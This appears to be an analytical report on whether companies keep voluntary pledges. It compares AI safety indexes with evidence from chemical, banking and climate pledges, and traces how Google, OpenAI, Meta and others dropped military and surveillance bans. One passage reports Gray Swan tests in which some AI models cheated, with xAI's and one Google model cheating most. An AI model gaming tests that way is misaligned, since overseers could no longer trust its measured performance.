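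The scoring rules are a more serious problem for anyone interested in broken promises, because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for constructive steps even when it was also doing the opposite. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By the same logic, a company could keep its point for publishing a ban on surveillance while selling surveillance tools.

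### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American scale, from A (4 points) to F (0 points).

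Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The table includes two of the six areas, safety frameworks and current harms. "Current harms" is supposed to cover "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", such as benchmark results and known incidents.

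| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | No |
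| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

(The accompanying text gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

Four of these companies were also in the White House study, and both studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, and Google above Meta. This agreement mildly supports both sets of scores, but both studies rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may agree because the same companies publish the most. Gray Swan's cheating tests are more independent evidence. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cheated far less than xAI's, which fits the grades, though Google also made the model that cheated most.

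### An "unreliable proxy"

The index's most relevant finding is that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This finding is based on a mismatch between what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and what their companies do commercially and politically. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's political conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for its shifting positions on state laws, including its opposition to SB 53. At xAI, Elon Musk personally supported an earlier California safety bill, while the company was silent on most policy questions.

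These examples are a good reason to discount executives' speeches, but they are weaker evidence about specific refusals. A company can lobby against a law and still enforce its own ban on, say, help with biological weapons.

The index compares policy and practice more directly in its findings on whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for some of its military work, and several leading companies, including Anthropic, for weakening their pause pledges.

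The grades make written commitments look slightly better. Converting the table's letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.7 between a company's grade for safety frameworks and its grade for current harms, so companies with better written plans tended to have better records. With only nine companies, that correlation is barely strong enough to rule out chance, and it falls below 0.6 without Anthropic. The same panel also gave both grades, so an expert who admired a company's framework may have been more forgiving about its harms.

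Companies with a published safety framework did not always get better grades for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, had published no framework but got better grades than Meta and xAI, which had each published one.

### How far to trust the index

The institute is not neutral. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. The panel includes campaigners for AI regulation, such as Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode. A panel less worried about extreme risks would probably have given higher grades for "existential safety", where no company got more than a D+.

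The two self-interested indicators can't have affected the results much. They are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights they would make up about 3% of the overall grade. Z.ai got a D− even though its chief executive was the only company head to sign the statement.

The survey, which had 35 questions about things companies rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and who tests their models, could matter more. The five companies that answered ranked above the four that didn't. By answering, a company can earn credit for work that outsiders don't know about, but it can also reveal problems. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A company with more problems to disclose has more reason not to reply.

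It is therefore unclear whether silence lowered the grades or the companies with the worst practices kept silent. xAI stopped answering in this edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. But reviewers also criticised it because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, which would have hurt its grade anyway.

The index may also be unfair to companies that let anyone download their models. One indicator scores companies on whether they prevent customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can control that training only if it keeps the model on its own servers, which puts Mistral, a French developer of open models, at a disadvantage. Openness also has public benefits that the indicator doesn't count, such as letting outside researchers inspect the model. But openness doesn't explain all of Mistral's poor result, since Meta released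 open models and still published a safety framework.

### The Seoul commitments and the election accord

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's index tracks seven of them. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Five out of seven is a modest result after two years, since a company can keep this promise by writing a document. The index does not cover the other nine companies, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung.

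Publishing a framework is also a weak test, because xAI passes it with a framework that contains only a vague pledge to pause. Even when the index describes a framework as substantially implemented, as it does Anthropic's, it relies on the company's own survey answer.

The Seoul text did contain a real refusal, in which the companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The index's entry on Seoul covers only whether companies signed, whether they published a framework and how far they had put it into practice, so it doesn't test this refusal. Testing it would require knowing each company's thresholds, its private test results and its decisions about models the public may never have heard of.

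There is even less evidence about the accord that technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024. They promised to help detect and label deceptive AI content about that year's elections, but the accord gave nobody the power to inspect the companies and set no common measure of success. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues scored a similar promise that companies had made to the White House. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had signed both agreements, got full marks for labelling. OpenAI, for example, had built a tool that estimates whether its image generator DALL-E 3 made a picture. The scores show that labelling tools existed, but not how much election material they caught or what the companies did with it.

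### What this kind of scoring misses

Both studies tend to treat a lack of disclosure as failure. Salesforce, a business software company, had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but Wang and colleagues gave it a zero because they found no evidence that the exercises covered the right risks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.

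Scoring silence as failure is defensible when sellers lose little by disclosing and buyers can check what they disclose. In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing, which pushes sellers to disclose. Neither condition holds for security arrangements. On other topics, scoring silence as failure rewards companies that employ people to write policies, and a long refusal list would score well even if the company ignored it.

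Most of the promises in these studies are also promises to do something. None of the 30 White House indicators covers whether a company turned down a customer, a product or a use. The closest is the promise to let only staff who need model weights access them.

Promises to do something leave different evidence from promises not to do something. A company that promises to reward people for finding flaws can point to a web page listing the rewards, but one that promises not to sell surveillance tools has nothing to show if it keeps its word. An outsider who finds no sign of a breach can't tell whether the company turned down offers, never received any, or made the sale in secret.

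Companies don't normally announce their own breaches, so researchers have to look for them in leaks, court cases and journalism. Wang and colleagues excluded those sources because they thought the scoring was fairer if each company controlled its own score. The Future of Life Institute used press reports, which makes its index better at finding bad conduct but more dependent on which companies reporters investigate.

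Neither study compares refusals that companies kept with refusals that they broke. A study that did so would need to record the date and exact wording of each refusal, the reason the company gave, and whether anyone had offered the company a large sum to abandon it. It would also need a separate measure of how safe each company's systems were, to show whether the companies that kept their refusals also had safer systems.

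Even a simple version of such a study would need more cases than are likely to be available. Suppose companies keep 80% of the refusals they make on reliability grounds and 50% of those they make on values grounds. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 40 refusals of each kind that companies had been seriously tempted to abandon. AI companies have published hundreds of use bans, but the public knows of only a few cases in which a company had to choose between a refusal and a large sum of money.

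## What voluntary pledges achieved in chemicals, banking and climate policy

Other industries have made voluntary promises for long enough that researchers can check them statistically. American chemical companies adopted a joint safety code in 1989, banks began refusing to finance coal around 2014, and more than a thousand companies set climate targets due in 2020. Some studies of these promises include a comparison group of companies that promised nothing, which the studies of AI companies lack.

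### The chemical industry's safety code

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

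Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes listing over 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should work on, but not how much pollution to cut. A company could use less paper in its offices and meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Members graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association, whose approach one of its own board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for doing badly.

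King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

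Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.40, but it was unlikely to be due to chance. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference could have been due to chance, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. They are therefore more confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it.

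They also compared emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about two. Perhaps membership protected companies from criticism, so campaigners focused on non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

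The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported large reductions since they signed up. A reader without the figures for non-members would have credited those reductions to Responsible Care.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. Other things being equal, an outsider who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been wrong slightly more often than right. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain from other members' advice and from the protection of membership.

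They contrast the programme with one in the American nuclear industry, where an association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects its members' plants. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An earlier study by Joseph Rees had credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of inspections.

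The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a reply to the research saying that the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The figures from the 1990s therefore describe an earlier version of the programme, which relied on its members' word.

### Banks that refuse to finance coal

A bank's coal policy is much closer to an AI company's refusal list, because it names business the bank will turn away. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) matched 126 policy statements from 82 banks to the borrowing of 486 companies that together produce about three-quarters of the world's coal.

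The policies differed so much that Green and Vallee translated each one into a logical formula and ran it on 14 hypothetical deals, such as a loan to an existing customer for a new coal-fired power station. They measured a policy's strength as the share of these deals that it forbids. The Japanese bank MUFG and Barclays both had coal policies, but MUFG scored 0.14 and Barclays scored 0.93. MUFG ruled out new coal power stations and one destructive type of mining, while Barclays also ruled out expansions and set a timetable for dropping companies that earn much of their revenue from coal.

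Banks mostly followed their coal policies. In the September 2024 revision of their paper, Green and Vallée estimate that a bank arranged about 26% less coal finance after adopting a policy, and the reduction was larger where the policy was stricter. Coal companies might have wanted less money, so Green and Vallée also compared banks that dealt with the same company in the same year. The banks with stricter policies still provided less.

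When the American coal producer CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line, nine banks that had supplied about $280 million of it left, some of them under binding coal policies. Other lenders, several of them small regional banks, added about $140 million, half of what the departing banks had supplied, which left the company with a $260 million line.

Across the whole sample, companies that had relied more on banks with strict policies borrowed less, by about 15% for each standard deviation of exposure (20% in a draft from January 2024), and their power stations were more likely to close. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies avoided a total of 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent, after subtracting the emissions from whatever replaced the coal power. The January draft's estimate of 1 gigaton did not subtract those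 emissions.

These refusals were real, but they cost the banks little. Coal made up only about 6% of lending at the median bank with a policy. American coal companies had also become poor customers. Wells Fargo noted in its policy that an index of their shares had fallen by more than 90% between 2011 and 2017. The banks' conduct shows that companies will keep a refusal that costs them some money, but it doesn't show that they would give up their fastest-growing business to keep one.

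### Banks that promised net zero

Many banks have also made a broader promise to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, formed in 2021, had to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors they lent to. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) used the European Central Bank's confidential loan records to see what changed after banks joined. Their data covered 331 banking groups. The 34 that were members included most of the largest banks and did over 60% of the lending.

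Sastry and colleagues compared lending in three ways at once: before and after a bank joined, to the sectors it had targeted and to others, and by members and non-members. In the strictest version, they looked only at firms that borrowed from several banks, so that they could compare how different banks treated the same firm in the same year.

They found no sign that members cut lending to the sectors they had targeted. The data rule out a cut of more than 2.7% relative to other banks, with 95% confidence. Members were slightly more likely than before to take on new customers in those sectors. Members also didn't seem to be persuading their borrowers to change, since firms that borrowed mainly from members were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions.

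In an earlier version of *Business as Usual*, Sastry and colleagues reported that banks with a commitment reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted. Banks without a commitment did much the same, so the commitment could not explain the reduction.

Joining did raise members' ratings from MSCI, a firm that grades companies on environmental and social conduct, by more than half a grade on average, and their environmental scores by 0.77 on a ten-point scale. As with Responsible Care, the companies that joined were not the cleanest. Before the alliance existed, 1.4% of its future members' global lending went to mining, including oil and gas, compared with 0.5% for other banks.

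### Was it the narrower promise that worked?

The two studies fit the conclusion that banks keep specific refusals and ignore general promises, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

| | Coal policies | Net-zero promises |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that made the promise | 74 with matched deals, worldwide | 34, in the euro area |
| Period | 2009–2021 | 2018–2023 |
| Lending covered | Bonds and large loans to coal companies | Nearly all loans to euro-area firms, plus global totals by sector |
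| Compared with | Banks with weaker policies or none | Banks outside the alliance |
| Main result | About 26% less coal finance | No detectable cut, and at most 2.7% |

Timing may explain part of the gap. A coal policy can forbid a deal this year, whereas the alliance's first targets were for 2030 and the loan data stop in 2023. A bank that planned to cut lending in 2028 would look the same in these data as one that planned no cuts. Large European banks were also prominent in both movements. If some of them had already cut their coal lending before they joined the alliance, the net-zero study's baseline would already include those cuts. The study's mining category also combines coal with oil, gas and metals, so a bank could stop lending for coal without changing the total much.

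Green and Vallee come closer to a direct test by controlling for how much each coal company had depended on banks that made broad climate commitments through another scheme, the Science Based Targets initiative. The effect of the coal policies hardly changed, so it was not just due to those banks' general concern about the climate.

Even a very specific refusal can fail. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied banks that had promised to limit lending to companies engaged in mountaintop removal, a form of coal mining that has raised many environmental concerns. The policies led to no meaningful change, and Green and Vallee read the results as showing that the banks did not follow their own rules.

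A company can also keep its pledge to refuse business and achieve nothing, because another company takes the business. Green and Vallee cite research on an American government campaign that pressed banks to drop certain kinds of customers, who moved to other banks. Coal companies had more trouble finding other lenders because the banks with coal policies had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt. If one AI company turns down a surveillance contract and a competitor accepts it, the surveillance goes ahead, but the refusal is still evidence about the first company.

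### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

A numerical target with a deadline should be the easiest kind of promise to check. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed up 1,041 companies that had told CDP, which collects climate data, that they would cut their emissions by a stated amount by 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
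|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

In 2017 Finnair said that by 2020 it would reduce the carbon intensity of its business by 17% from 2013 levels. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention that target but contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

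Some of the companies that stopped reporting on their targets had replaced them with more ambitious ones, but others seem to have been hiding a failure. Of the vanished targets whose outcome Jiang and colleagues could calculate from published emissions, 63% would have been missed. If that share holds for all 320 companies, about 200 of them missed their targets, and roughly 70% of all failures were never reported as failures. The pandemic is a poor explanation, since only 15% of the vanished targets disappeared in 2020.

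Hardly anyone noticed when companies missed their targets. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 companies that had missed theirs, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. Newspapers covered three of the failures. Companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when they announced the targets, but the researchers found no significant reaction to missed targets in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals.

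The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted them. In the days around the coverage, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by about 4% and 6%, after adjusting for market movements, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little about share prices, but companies have less reason to admit failures when those that do so are the ones that suffer.

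The 61% success rate should also be treated with some caution, because the companies reported their own results and there was no comparison group to show how many would have cut their emissions anyway. The reports had some basis, since the companies that claimed success did reduce emissions more than those that admitted failure.

### Wording, checks and penalties

Specific wording helped mainly by making breaches detectable, which is of little use if nobody checks. Researchers could test the coal policies because each one implied a yes or no for a particular deal. But the promises on mountaintop mining were specific too, and so were the 2020 targets, a third of which disappeared.

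Outside monitoring has to check what companies do as well as the targets they set. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had United Nations monitoring and required an independent body to validate each bank's targets within four years, which made it one of the strictest climate schemes for banks. But validating a target doesn't show whether a bank has changed its lending. The 2020 targets disappeared less often at companies that got more press coverage of their emissions and in countries with a freer press, but more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may have preferred dropping a target to missing it.

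The evidence on penalties is thinner. Responsible Care never used its power to expel members. The alliance could remove a bank for failing to report its progress, but it was unclear whether a bank that reported poor progress faced any sanction. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reports that its members later voted to loosen the rules. The nuclear institute is the only one of these schemes backed by a regulator, and the only one with a reputation for changing its members' conduct. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. That is plausible, but none of these studies isolated the effect of penalties.

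The coal policies worked without a formal penalty. Activists and investors put pressure on the banks, and the campaign group Reclaim Finance published a score for each policy. Compliance costs were modest, and anyone with access to commercial loan databases could look for breaches.

### Reasons AI companies may behave differently

Statistics need numbers that AI can't supply. King and Lenox had about 1,500 firms, and their estimate of 0.045 had a standard error of 0.014. With only the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, and everything else unchanged, the standard error would be about ten times as large:

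0.014 × √(1,500 / 16) ≈ 0.14

The observed gap between members and non-members would have to be about six times as large to rule out chance.

Pledges may be easier to keep when few companies make them, though. A handful of AI developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms can, and King and Lenox list the small number of companies among the possible reasons for the nuclear programme's success. They also note that competition law often limits how far companies in a trade association can punish one another, which could be an obstacle for AI companies too.

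AI also changes much faster than coal power or banking. Coal-fired power stations run for decades and companies keep the same banks for years, so a bank's 2015 coal policy still described the same sort of deal in 2021. An AI company's promise may refer to a danger test or a type of product that is out of date within a year, which gives the company both good reasons and convenient excuses to rewrite it. AI companies also face a growing temptation to break their promises, because the military and surveillance work they have renounced becomes more valuable as their systems improve. Banks, by contrast, were leaving an industry that many investors already disliked.

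Outsiders can see little of what AI companies do, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. Factories report pounds of named chemicals, and Europe's central bank records nearly every business loan above €25,000. No public register lists the customers an AI company has turned away, the uses it has allowed without announcing them, or the models it has trained but not released.

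## Bans on military and surveillance uses that were later removed

No register tracks whether AI companies keep their use bans, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Google's is the best documented. In 2018 Google gave up a military contract and published a list of things it would not build. It kept the list for more than six years, then removed the bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

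### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help its analysts interpret video from a fleet of 1,100 drones. The software labelled buildings, vehicles and other objects, partly to help the military improve the targeting of its strikes on the Islamic State. Google won an 18-month contract that September. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor, ECS Federal.

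Reporters revealed the contract in March 2018. Nearly a dozen employees resigned and several thousand signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) show Google's business development team expected this kind of work to bring in $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year. On 1 June, Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract.

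Even $250 million was only about 0.2% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google also gave up less than the announcement suggested. It kept working on Maven until March 2019, then let the company that replaced it run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Maven continued under Palantir, and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* puts the programme's size at $13 billion today.

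### The list of June 2018

Days after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it listed four things:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
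- anything built for a purpose that breaks generally accepted rules of international law or human rights

Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", but said it was willing to adapt them. It said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

None of the four items cites a test or a failure of Google's systems. Google refused these uses because of values, so the refusals are evidence of what its leaders and staff found objectionable, but hardly any evidence of competence. It also isn't clear that the list would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels trucks in drone footage helps people bomb them, but a lawyer could describe its "principal purpose" as analysing video.

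### What the ban cost, and what it allowed

In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The decision is poor evidence of competence in AI safety because Google's principles were only one of its reasons. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google as saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, adds that Google disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company.

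A company that expects to lose gives up little by not bidding. If Google thought it had a 5% chance of winning, it gave up an expected $500 million in revenue over the life of the contract and avoided the work of bidding. Detrick also notes that some people wondered why the principles ruled out JEDI when Google was still working on Dragonfly, a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship.

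Even before Google changed it, the 2018 list allowed a lot of military business. The Next Web reports that in December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI. Since 2021 Google has also supplied cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. Google told TechRadar (*Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*) that it follows its AI principles and that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as providing AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers.

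The one lasting harm from dropping the $9 million contract was to Google's reputation with a very large customer. It persisted for eight years, which is more harm than most refusals do. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the report while describing Turner's attempt, as a researcher there, to stop Google's later Pentagon deal.

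### The removal

On 4 February 2025 Google announced that it was updating its principles "to focus on three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The table shows what happened to the four items.

| 2018: Google will not pursue | February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
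| Weapons | Removed |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Removed |
| Purposes that contravene international law and human rights | Google's work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both |

The two items that survive in some form always left the most to Google's judgement. An outsider can often tell whether something is a weapon, but can't check how Google privately weighs benefits against risks.

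Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, gives several reasons for it. AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and democracies should win the "global competition taking place for AI leadership". The post doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, or say that Google had removed anything, so readers had to compare the old page with the new one to find out.

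### What Google has sold since

Five months later the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, presented it as a way to speed up the military's use of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got similar contracts. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used documents from a lawsuit to show that the four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

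In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first AI model on GenAI.mil, a platform for all Pentagon staff. Google Cloud describes the work there as unclassified and routine, such as summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails. But in the announcement by the War Department (2025), as the Pentagon by then called itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department was "pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence as a fighting force". In April 2026 Google extended the arrangement to classified networks, for "any lawful government purpose".

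Google's case only loosely fits the invented example of a company that promises to stay out of a growing market and breaks the promise when the market gets big enough. The 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million in total, less than Google had once expected from Maven-style work in a single year, and Alphabet's revenue had more than doubled in the meantime. Google may have cared more about the contracts that would follow, or about its relations with a government that was suing it over alleged monopolies. In a memo, Turner had warned colleagues about this pressure from the government and predicted that Google would give in to the Pentagon.

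Google's staff put much less pressure on the company in 2026 than in 2018. About 4,000 people signed the 2018 petition, nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees at the time. The 2026 letter against the classified deal gathered around 1,000 signatures, about 0.5% of some 190,000 employees. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven said the difference arose because Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, and because layoffs had weakened workers across the industry.

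Several people left, including Turner, Sofia Liguori, the engineer Biddle interviewed, and a director whose resignation Collins (2026) covered in "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". They objected more to the contracts than to the earlier change of wording. There is no sign that Google lost customers. Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the day after the principles changed, but the company had published its annual results on the same day as the new principles, and investors were disappointed with its cloud sales and spending plans.

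### OpenAI and Meta

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version kept the ban on developing weapons but removed the reference to the military. In its note on the change, OpenAI said only that it had made the policy clearer and more specific to each service. After a reporter noticed the removal, OpenAI said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. Common Dreams describes the rewrite as "opening the door to lucrative Pentagon contracts". In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and the $200 million contract followed in 2025. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that ChatGPT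 later joined Gemini on GenAI.mil.

The new ban on weapons uses is narrower than the old ban on military uses, and harder to check. Anyone who learned that a customer was an army would know that the sale broke the old rule. To check the new one, an outsider would need to see what the army types, because it could be using the chatbot to plan a strike or to order boots.

Meta released its Llama 2 model in July 2023 with a policy that banned "military, warfare" and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 it announced an exception for American government agencies that work on defence and national security, and for their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It soon made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta gave the model away, so the ban had cost it no visible revenue, and it couldn't enforce the ban against people who had downloaded a copy. Days before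 the November announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early Llama model to build a military chatbot. Those who obeyed the ban were presumably law-abiding American contractors, which would explain why Meta changed it.

Anthropic also loosened its rules in this period. In June 2024 it said it would write exceptions to its usage policy into contracts with selected government agencies, so that they could use Claude for tasks like analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. The surveillance ban was later central to its dispute with the Pentagon.

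### Three refusals in one week

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies announced limits on face recognition within four days of each other. All three refusals were partly about values, but there was also evidence that the technology worked badly. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

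IBM went first, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June 2020 that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition and opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £55 million to develop a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, with face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the service wasn't general purpose, so the meaning of the promise depended on that qualifier.

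Amazon announced its moratorium two days after IBM's and limited it to one year, hoping that Congress would use the time to pass a law. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. Amazon's terms of service define the moratorium narrowly, barring police departments from using the face comparison feature of its Rekognition software in criminal investigations but allowing its use in searches for missing people.

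Microsoft said on 11 June 2020 that it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". The promise didn't cover federal agencies, and within days the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to interest the Drug Enforcement Administration in the technology. But Microsoft has kept its promise about police departments, and in 2024 it added a similar ban to the terms of the service through which it offers OpenAI's models.

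These refusals cost the companies little revenue. IBM earned little from face recognition, Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers for the technology, and the Washington Post found in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police users, paid about $7 a month.

### The cases side by side

| Refusal | Made | Cost at the time | Changed | What was different by then | Announced? | Penalty |
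|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | June 2018 | Maven, with hopes of $250 million a year, and perhaps a chance at JEDI | February 2025: both bans removed | Rivals were selling to the military, and a new US government had just taken office | New principles announced, removal not mentioned | Protests and resignations, mostly over later contracts |
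| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" uses | By 2023 | No known customers lost | January 2024: narrowed to weapons and harm | ChatGPT was a mass-market product, and Pentagon work was on offer | As a clarification | None known |
| Meta: no "military, warfare" uses of Llama | July 2023 | None visible, as the model was free | November 2024: US agencies and contractors exempted, then allies | Researchers linked to China's army had used Llama anyway | Yes | None known |
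| IBM: no "general purpose" face recognition | June 2020 | Little revenue | 2023: new contract under a narrow reading | A British government contract worth about £55 million | No, and IBM denies any breach | Bad press |
| Amazon: no police use of face recognition for a year | June 2020 | Very little | May 2021: extended indefinitely | Congress had passed no law | Yes | Not applicable |
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police until there is a national law | June 2020 | No existing customers, it said | Not lifted, and extended to another service in 2024 | Congress had passed no law | Yes | Not applicable |

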